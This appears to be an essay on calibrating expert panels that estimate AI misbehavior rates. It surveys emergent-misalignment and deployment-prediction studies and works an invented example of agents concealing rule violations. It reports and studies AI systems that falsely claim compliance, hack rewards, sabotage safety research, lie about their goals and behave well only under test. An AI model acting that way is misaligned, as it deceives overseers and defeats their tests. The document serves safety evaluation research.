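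Taking only the best expert on each topic gives 60% accuracy. Wen and colleagues present this as a ceiling for human performance, because they picked the best experts using the same answers that they scored. But 60% is lower than one would expect from luck, since the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs will get about 69% right on average.

The experts also didn't agree with each other much more than guessers would. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, and five people flipping coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The coin-flip rate is above 50% because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

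These experts had little ability to predict which idea would win, at least on these pairs. The study can't show whether they knew this, because it collected only a choice and a reason. An expert who was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated if they had said 50% for every pair, but badly overconfident if they had said 95%. Asking for a probability as well would have distinguished these cases and taken only a few seconds per pair.

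General ability doesn't seem to be enough for language models either. Before fine-tuning, the leading models that Wen and colleagues tried did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models trained on past results can match or beat frontier models. People might also improve with practice on hundreds of scored examples, but nobody has tested this with alignment researchers.

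### Rates before and after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with real users. They took users' conversations with the previous model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted how many of the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's conversations with real users.

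Across three releases, the predictions were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses and scoring rule in advance. Contrary to one hypothesis, the simulation was slightly less accurate on average than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors.

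The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

This miss may have decided the whole comparison. If N is the number of replies, K the number showing the behavior, and p the predicted rate, the score is

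−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

This score is proper, and lower values are better. Over 100,000 replies, the calculator-hacking forecast scores about 73 points worse than a perfect forecast. Over all 20 behaviors combined, the simulation scored about 65 points worse than the no-change assumption. A 21-fold miss on a behavior a hundred times rarer would have added less than one point. The interval score on a logarithmic scale avoids this dependence on how common a behavior is.

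The team's record-keeping is a good model for a panel. They filed forecasts before the release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards they found and reported two mistakes. In one, they had entered the baseline, the previous model's rate of fabricated facts, as 74 per 100,000 instead of about 268, which made their own method look better. A panel's organizers could make a similar mistake in an answer key, so someone independent should check the key before scoring.

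No experts gave ranges in this study, but its data can be used to estimate roughly how wide such ranges should be. Williams and colleagues list actual rates for nine kinds of disallowed content before and after three releases, for a total of 27 changes. A range from half to twice the old rate would have contained the new rate in 19 cases (70%), and a range from a quarter to four times the old rate would have contained it in 25 (93%). The two exceptions both involved extremist content, the rarest kind. An expert with no special knowledge of the next model could therefore start with the wider range, which spans a factor of 16, as a 90% range and narrow it only with a good reason. Because this width comes from the same 27 changes, organizers should check it on later models.

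A model's behavior in tests can differ from its behavior in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify which transcripts came from tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. If models behave better when they notice a test, an expert who predicts test results accurately could still underestimate misbehavior in real use.

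Panels can also give ranges only for behaviors someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured. Some behaviors are also too rare to measure with simulated conversations. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

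### The same answers, different rates

The correct answer to a calibration question about AI behavior depends a lot on how researchers measured the rate. In most studies of emergent misalignment, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. The researchers discard answers that score below 50 on coherence and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 on alignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* includes the judge's instructions. The judge is told that the researchers want to avoid missing any harmful cases, which may lead it to score harshly.

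The choice of test questions may matter even more. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions but only 5.7% of the time on the preregistered questions. An expert who predicted 3% to 10% would have been right only about the preregistered set. The answer format also matters, since Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code, which resembled the training data.

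Some of the measured misalignment may not be real. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences about aesthetics or excrement. The standard method labeled 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers misaligned, respectively, close to some published rates for models trained on harmful data. The paper concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment, but a judge that mislabels strange answers as malicious would produce the same figures. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* manually checked similar results and found that the usual method overstates the effect, which supports this second explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), excluding answers close to the subject of the training data cut the misalignment rate by about a third.

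An AI judge that is accurate on most answers can still greatly overestimate how often a rare behavior occurs. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its AI judge with human judgments on 320 answers. The judge flagged 85.1% of the misaligned answers and correctly cleared 98.9% of the others. With that accuracy, it would measure a true rate of 20% as about 18%, but a true rate of 0.1% as about 1.2%, because nearly all the answers it flagged would be false alarms. An expert who correctly predicted 0.05% to 0.2% would then score very poorly. For rare behaviors, people should check every answer the judge flags.

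The direction of a change in misalignment is more stable across scoring cutoffs than the misalignment rate itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five different cutoffs to 509,453 scored answers, and the direction of the change was the same in more than 96% of its comparisons whichever cutoff it used. Organizers can therefore rely more on questions about which of two models will misbehave more, or whether a change in training will help, than on questions about the exact rate, although applying Bayes' rule requires the rates.

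*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight separate behaviors, including deception and hostility toward humans, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so it would be better to ask experts about deception alone than about "misaligned answers".

According to Evans, models trained the same way on the same data also end up misaligned to different degrees. Question writers should therefore specify whether they mean one trained model or the average of several. An expert's range should be wider for a single model, because it has to cover the variation between training runs.

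To make the answer clear, organizers usually write the whole measurement procedure into the question, including the judge, the cutoffs, the test questions and the number of runs. But the experts are then predicting the output of that procedure, so someone who knows that the judge is harsh will score well without understanding the model any better. Organizers can reduce this advantage by using several judges or publishing the judge's error rates before the experts answer.

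### Systems that researchers made misaligned

Most of these measurements concern ordinary models, so they help mainly with estimating the likelihood of a behavior in aligned systems. Model organisms help with estimating it in misaligned ones. The insecure-code models were an early example, but they were awkward to work with because the best open one gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The method works even on very small models, so a lab could cheaply train a new set for each panel.

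Panels could practice on complete likelihood ratios. Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with a harmless version that has the same prompts but good answers. Experts could give one range for how often the harmful version of a model will deceive users and another for the harmless version. The organizers would then measure both rates and compare their ratio with the experts' ranges. Nobody appears to have done this. It would directly test the skill a panel needs and show whether experts make larger errors about the misaligned model or the aligned one.

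These models show their misalignment openly. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the insecure-code model listed leading Nazis and explained each choice. A system that was hiding its goals would name someone respectable. Suppose a model organism gives hostile answers to such questions 20% of the time and an aligned model does so 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a hostile answer is then 200. If a system that conceals its misalignment also gives hostile answers 0.1% of the time, its ratio is 1, and the test can't distinguish it from an aligned model. An expert who had learned from model organisms to expect 20% would greatly overestimate its rate of hostile answers. This makes the general doubt about whether skill on calibration questions carries over to target questions especially serious here.

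Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating, in a setup close to its normal training. The model learned to cheat and then became more broadly misaligned, even trying to sabotage safety research. When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get reward, then claimed in its reply that it only wanted to be helpful. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models it used internally, which it had trained only to answer every request.

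These cases would make better calibration questions than models trained on bad advice, because the misalignment was a side effect of training for something else. An organizer could ask experts how often the cheating model's reasoning would reveal its misalignment and, separately, how often its replies would. This would test whether experts allow for concealment. But researchers know about such cases only because the misalignment was visible somewhere. An expert could predict all of them well and still not know how a system behaves when it keeps its goals out of its reasoning as well as its replies.

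## A worked elicitation for one AI behavior

An AI agent breaks a rule while working alone, then writes a final report that hides the violation. The agent's developer wants to know how strongly this points to misalignment. The panel in this example is invented, as are all numbers not credited to a named source.

### Writing the question

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured almost exactly this behavior. It gave 12 open-weight models office tasks at seven fictional organizations, with nobody to ask for permission. The only way to finish a task was to break a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. An AI judge sorted the final reports from 178 violations. In 60 the agent falsely said it had complied, and in two it left the violation out. In 49 it described what it had done without saying that this broke a rule, and in 67 it disclosed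 the violation.

Agents therefore concealed 35% of these violations if only false and missing reports count as concealment, and 62% if vague descriptions count too. The panel uses the narrower definition because an honest agent that misunderstood the rule could easily write a vague description.

The agent must also have had a chance to know about the rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) says an agent "knew and did not disclose" only if its written reasoning shows that it recognized the conflict, as was the case in 454 of 467 cheating episodes. But a system that hides its goals may keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. The panel's question requires only that the rule appeared in a tool's output before the violation, which a program can check.

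Disclosure depends heavily on the model. In Lee and colleagues' sample, Gemma 4 26B disclosed one violation out of 20 and Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed nine out of ten. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar gap in whether agents reported a teammate's cheating. Claude models mentioned it in at least 86.7% of their reports, and the other models in at most 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor raised the overall share only from 29% to 31%.

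Lee and colleagues told agents not to stop until the task was done and sent them back to work up to six times, which raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. The judge sorted only reports written under this pressure, so the rate of concealment without it is unknown.

The panel's question reads:

> Model X works alone on Unfinished-Bench tasks, with the rule in an internal document and the usual instructions to keep going. Imagine 1,000 aligned systems as capable as model X. Each has just broken the rule, after the rule appeared in a tool's output. How many will send a final report that says they followed the rule or omits the violation? Give a number you are 95% sure is too low, then one you are 95% sure is too high.

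The experts then answer the same question for 1,000 misaligned systems. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the expert's belief.

For calibration, the researchers estimate how many of its first 200 violations model X will conceal. Two people will classify each report and a third will settle disagreements, because when Lee and colleagues' AI judge classified 21 runs a second time, it gave the same report type in only 18. For a model like GLM 5.3, which broke document rules in two of 194 tasks, collecting 200 violations would take about 19,400 runs.

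The test would take fewer resources if each run started from a transcript in which the agent seems to have already broken the rule. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such transcripts to test whether a model flags the earlier misbehavior or continues it. But a model that detects that it didn't write the transcript might readily report a violation it didn't commit and still hide its own, so experts would need to answer a separate question about this test.

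The organizers also have to define the two hypotheses. Here an aligned system tries to do what its developers and users want, even when nobody will check, but it can make mistakes. A misaligned system has some other goal or habit that it follows even when this conflicts with what its developers and users want. Neither definition mentions reports, because if "aligned" meant "always reports honestly", the likelihood of a false report from an aligned system would be zero by definition, and a single false report would prove misalignment.

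Aligned systems need a likelihood above zero. OpenAI has trained a model to write a separate "confession" after each answer, which is rewarded only for honesty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI attributes most confession errors to honest confusion. If the 4.4% is a share of all runs, and the model misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the runs where it misbehaved. The panel's question avoids this ambiguity by counting only systems that have broken the rule.

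### Types of misaligned system

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives AI training tends to reinforce, describes three kinds of system that could do well in training, any of which might be misaligned. The three kinds would probably write different reports.

- Score-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to it. They will hide a violation if they expect an admission to lower their score.
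- Schemers want something later, such as power, and behave well now so that developers will deploy them. They will report honestly whenever they may be in a test.
- Bundles of habits have no single goal. One habit might be to report success whatever happened.

The boundaries depend on the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that when developers train a model to confess, they reward the confession separately from the task. A score-seeker could therefore lie in its ordinary report and then confess. Schemers can also make mistakes, because passing the transcript test every time would require a misaligned model to tell its own misbehavior from a planted history, always flag the planted one and never accidentally flag its own.

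The organizers ask each expert for the share of each type and, separately, for how often that type would conceal a violation. Two of the experts, Mara and Nils, give these middle estimates:

| Type | Conceals a violation | Share, Mara | Share, Nils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeker | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Bundle of habits | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Schemer | As often as an aligned system | 20% | 55% |

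Mara thinks aligned systems conceal about 2% of violations by mistake, and Nils thinks about 10%. Mara's likelihood for misaligned systems is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 34%. Nils's is about 22%. They agree about how score-seekers and bundles of habits behave, so instead of discussing the reports further, they should discuss why Nils expects so many schemers.

The shares have to describe misaligned systems that break the rule in this test, because a careful schemer may never break it and so would have nothing to report. If half of misaligned systems are score-seekers that break the rule in 60% of runs, and half are schemers that break it in 10%, then 86% of the rule-breakers are score-seekers. The prior probability of misalignment should also already take the violation into account, since the panel's likelihoods cover only what the report adds.

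### Twenty honest reports

The types matter even more when there are several reports. Say that half of misaligned systems conceal 40% of their violations and the other half never conceal any. The likelihood of one honest report is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. It is tempting to conclude that the likelihood of 20 honest reports is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. But all 20 come from the same system, which is of one type or the other:

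0.5 × 0.6²⁰ + 0.5 × 1²⁰ ≈ 0.50

The average rate fails because each honest report makes it more likely that a misaligned system is of the type that never conceals. The first report raises that probability from 50% to 62.5%, so the likelihood of a second honest report is 0.85 instead of 0.8. After five honest reports, the likelihood of a sixth is about 0.97.

If aligned systems always report honestly, 20 honest reports lower a 10% prior probability of misalignment to about 5.3%, and another thousand would leave it there. The mistaken calculation gives 0.13% after the first 20 reports.

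*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a safety argument with this flaw. The argument starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves in 1% of tests, independently each time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of misalignment are below 1 to 20,000. If a tenth of misaligned AIs behaved well in every test, the odds would still be about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%.

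Instead of "never", an expert may prefer to say that the second half conceal between 0% and 10% of their violations. The likelihood of 20 honest reports could then be from 6% to 50%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, handle the same difficulty in safety-critical software. Their assessor states only how probable it is that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges, and they then find the prior distribution that fits those statements and gives the worst answer. They warn that which prior is worst depends on the claim being assessed. A developer deciding whether 20 honest reports are reassuring should use the 50%, since that makes the reports weaker evidence of alignment.

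The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent once the type is known. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* compares this with medical tests, where a sick patient who gets a false negative will probably get another from the same kind of test. Similarly, twenty versions of one payment task may provide little more evidence than a single run.

Varying the test is therefore more useful than repeating it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model reward for bad behavior. A score-seeker that believes the offer should take it, while a schemer may decline because it has more to gain from staying hidden. A model looks like a score-seeker if it conceals violations in ordinary reports, confesses when confessing is rewarded, and accepts reward for lying. Collecting 20 ordinary reports could not show this.

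### Combining three experts

Mara, Nils and a third expert, Omar, now give their ranges. Three is too few for a real panel, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

| Expert | Aligned systems conceal | Misaligned systems conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1% to 4% | 20% to 50% |
| Nils | 5% to 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Omar | 10% to 40% | 30% to 70% |

Their written reasons explain why they disagree most about aligned systems. Omar thinks the models in Unfinished-Bench are mostly aligned but sloppy, so he starts from their 35%. Mara expects an aligned system to resemble Qwen 3.8 27B, which never falsely reported compliance. But that record covers only ten violations, which is too little evidence for her upper end of 4%, since a model that concealed 26% of its violations would still have about a 5% chance of concealing none in ten.

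One way to combine the ranges is to take the envelope, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. Another is to average the experts' distributions with equal weights. A third is to weight the distributions according to each expert's answers to calibration questions, as in Cooke's classical model. In this example, Nils gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each. The calculations assume that each expert's belief follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale.

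| Method | Aligned | Misaligned | Likelihood ratio from extreme ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 1% to 40% | 10% to 70% | 0.25 to 70 |
| Equal weights | 1.3% to 32% | 13% to 63% | 0.4 to 49 |
| Performance weights | 2% to 24% | 11% to 52% | 0.4 to 26 |

The envelope shows the full extent of the disagreement but not how many people hold each view. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) recommends it when an analyst is confident only that at least one of the estimates contains the truth, but warns that one very wide estimate can dominate all the others. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives an extreme case. If one source gives a value of almost 0 and another almost 1, the envelope covers nearly the whole scale, even if all the other sources agree on a number in between.

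With equal weights, the pooled distribution gives about a 32% chance that aligned systems conceal fewer than 4% of violations, and nearly all of that probability comes from Mara's estimate. With performance weights, the chance is about 11%. Performance weights therefore mostly favor Nils's view, which is reasonable only if his skill on the calibration questions extends to systems that nobody has tested.

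The 2018 paper suggests geometric pooling as a compromise. For a yes-or-no event, this means averaging the experts' log-odds. Applied to the middles of the three ranges with equal weights, it gives about 8% for aligned systems and 34% for misaligned ones, a ratio of about 4. Averaging the distributions gives 12% and 36%, a ratio of about 3. The results differ mostly because Mara's very low figure for aligned systems has more influence on a logarithmic scale.

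Pooling causes another problem when there are several reports. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) points out that an average of experts' probabilities may not treat events as independent, even when every expert does. Suppose one expert says misaligned systems conceal each violation with probability 0.2, another says 0.5, and both consider the violations independent. Their likelihoods for two concealed violations are 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.145, but squaring the average rate of 0.35 gives 0.1225. The organizers should calculate each expert's likelihood for the whole series and then pool the results.

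### Widening the ranges

Each expert also answered 20 calibration questions, and their 90% ranges contained the true value for 36 of the 60 answers (60%). If their errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.95 times as wide. Sixty answers are too few to estimate this factor precisely. Even if they were independent, it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6.

Widening every range by 1.95 on the log-odds scale changes Mara's range for aligned systems from 1%–4% to 0.5%–7.6%, and Omar's from 10%–40% to 4.5%–61%. The pooled ranges with equal weights become 0.8% to 47% for aligned systems and 8% to 76% for misaligned ones. The ratios from the extreme ends are now:

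- envelope: 0.07 to 160
- equal weights: 0.16 to 90
- performance weights: 0.13 to 44

At the low end of all three, a concealed violation is evidence that the system is aligned, which none of the experts believes. The organizers should also check how often the pooled ranges contain the true answers to the calibration questions. Pooling has already made these ranges wider than most of the individual ones, so they may not need the full correction.

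### From two ranges to one ratio

The ranges for the ratios are so wide partly because each end combines opposite ends of the two likelihood ranges. An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate for misaligned systems is below its range, and a 5% chance that the rate for aligned systems is above its range. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 400.

The errors in the two estimates may not be independent. Nils gives 5% to 20% for aligned systems and 10% to 40% for misaligned ones, before any widening. The extreme ends give a ratio between 0.5 and 8. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for his ratio is roughly 0.75 to 5.3. But Nils may be unsure only about how strictly the judges will classify reports, which would raise or lower both rates together. In that case, the ratio is 2 at both ends (10/5 and 40/20), and Nils is certain of it, though neither of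 his ranges shows this.

The organizers can find out by asking Nils to imagine learning that aligned systems conceal 20% of violations, the top of his range, and then asking what rate he would expect from misaligned systems. If he says 40%, his errors in the two estimates are correlated, and if he keeps his original range, they are independent.

They can also ask for the ratio directly: "How many times as often would misaligned systems conceal a violation?" Mara answers 8 to 25, Nils 1.3 to 3 and Omar 1.5 to 4. Pooling these with equal weights gives a ratio of 1.4 to 20, much narrower than the 0.4 to 49 from the pooled likelihoods. Widening each answer by the same factor of 1.95, this time on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1 to 29. With a 10% prior, the posterior probability of misalignment is then between 10% and 76%. Using the same factor assumes that experts are as overprecise about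 ratios as about rates. The organizers should test this assumption with calibration questions about ratios.

A ratio alone doesn't determine how much an honest report would matter. If a ratio of 2 comes from likelihoods of 20% and 10%, an honest report hardly matters. If it comes from 100% and 50%, an honest report rules out misalignment. So the panel also needs at least one of the likelihoods.

Keeping each expert's answers together can also change the decision. This happens with just Nils and Omar if the developer again withdraws any model that is more likely misaligned than not. Their original ranges allow a ratio of at most 8 for Nils and 7 for Omar, so with a 10% prior both would keep the model. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* explains that when experts agree on the best action, any weighted average of their views also favors it, so averaging would lead to the same decision. But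 the envelope combines Omar's 70% with Nils's 5%, which gives a ratio of 14 and a posterior of 61%, so the developer would withdraw the model.

With Mara back on the panel, the experts really do disagree. The middles of her ranges give a ratio of about 16 and a posterior of 64%, while the other two experts' posteriors are about 20%. A developer that adopted the equal-weight pool as its own belief would need only the average likelihoods, 36% and 12%, which give a posterior of 25%. Hanea and colleagues note that when experts belong to different schools of thought, there is a case for showing the decision maker a portfolio of estimates instead of one combined answer. That seems right here, so the developer should see all three ratios and the main reason they differ, which is that the experts disagree about how often an aligned system would make a false report.

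### When the hypothesis is too vague

An expert may refuse to answer because "misaligned" could mean almost anything, and this refusal is often justified. *Bayesian updating in real life* argues that people can give a meaningful likelihood only if they understand a hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it is true and work out what else would follow.

The organizers should first ask what is missing. If the system's goal is missing, they can replace "misaligned" with one of the types. If the situation is missing, they can say whether the agent expects anyone to check its report. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend splitting a scenario into parts and writing down every assumption. Their order-of-magnitude bands may also help an expert who can't give a more exact estimate.

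Too much detail is also a problem. The likelihood for "a schemer that lies in every report" is 100%, but the developer learns nothing from this unless someone also estimates how common such schemers are.

No list of types will be complete, so the organizers should add "other" and ask for its share. If Mara gives it 10%, shrinks the other shares in proportion and has no idea how such systems behave, her likelihood for misaligned systems runs from 31% to 41%, which is a modest effect. The same 10% would matter much more on the aligned side, where her 2% would become 1.8% to 11.8% and the ratio could fall from 17 to below 3. If an expert still can't answer, the organizers should accept that, as the climate study did.

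### Choosing the panel

Hanea and colleagues advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, age, experience and gender, since these are a rough guide to whether they think differently. They also advise inviting a few extra people in case some drop out. For this question, the panel needs people who debug coding agents every day as well as people who study scheming. The debuggers will know much more about innocent false reports, which caused most of the disagreement here. Experts who help write the questions shouldn't answer them.

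Experts who have read the same papers provide less information than the same number of independent experts. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.6, three experts provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The organizers could ask which results each expert relied on. If everyone names Unfinished-Bench, the panel is largely restating the same 178 reports, so its agreement should be given little weight.

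Staff of the company that built model X know it best, but they may have shares in the company or a manager who will read the results. Excluding them would lose that knowledge, so it may be better to include them and publish the result with and without their answers. Hanea and colleagues say it is better if the analyst and the facilitator are neutral about the decision, so neither should work for the developer. Publishing the answers without names would also help, since a researcher known for warning about AI may not want to give a reassuring number publicly, and a company's safety lead may not want to give an alarming one.

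Asking experts before anyone has seen the agent's report reduces the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose Mara wants to sound alarmed and raises her likelihood for misaligned systems from 34% to 60%. A concealed violation becomes stronger evidence of misalignment, but an honest report also becomes stronger evidence against it, lowering a 10% prior for misalignment to 4.3% instead of 7%. An expert who doesn't know which report will arrive can't be sure which way exaggerating will move the conclusion.

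This protection fails for the aligned systems. If Mara instead lowers their likelihood from 2% to 0.2%, a concealed violation becomes ten times stronger evidence, while the effect of an honest report barely changes. Exaggerating the lower end of the range for aligned systems therefore matters most and has the least downside. Organizers should require the most detailed reasons for that number and ask several calibration questions about similarly rare behaviors in ordinary models.
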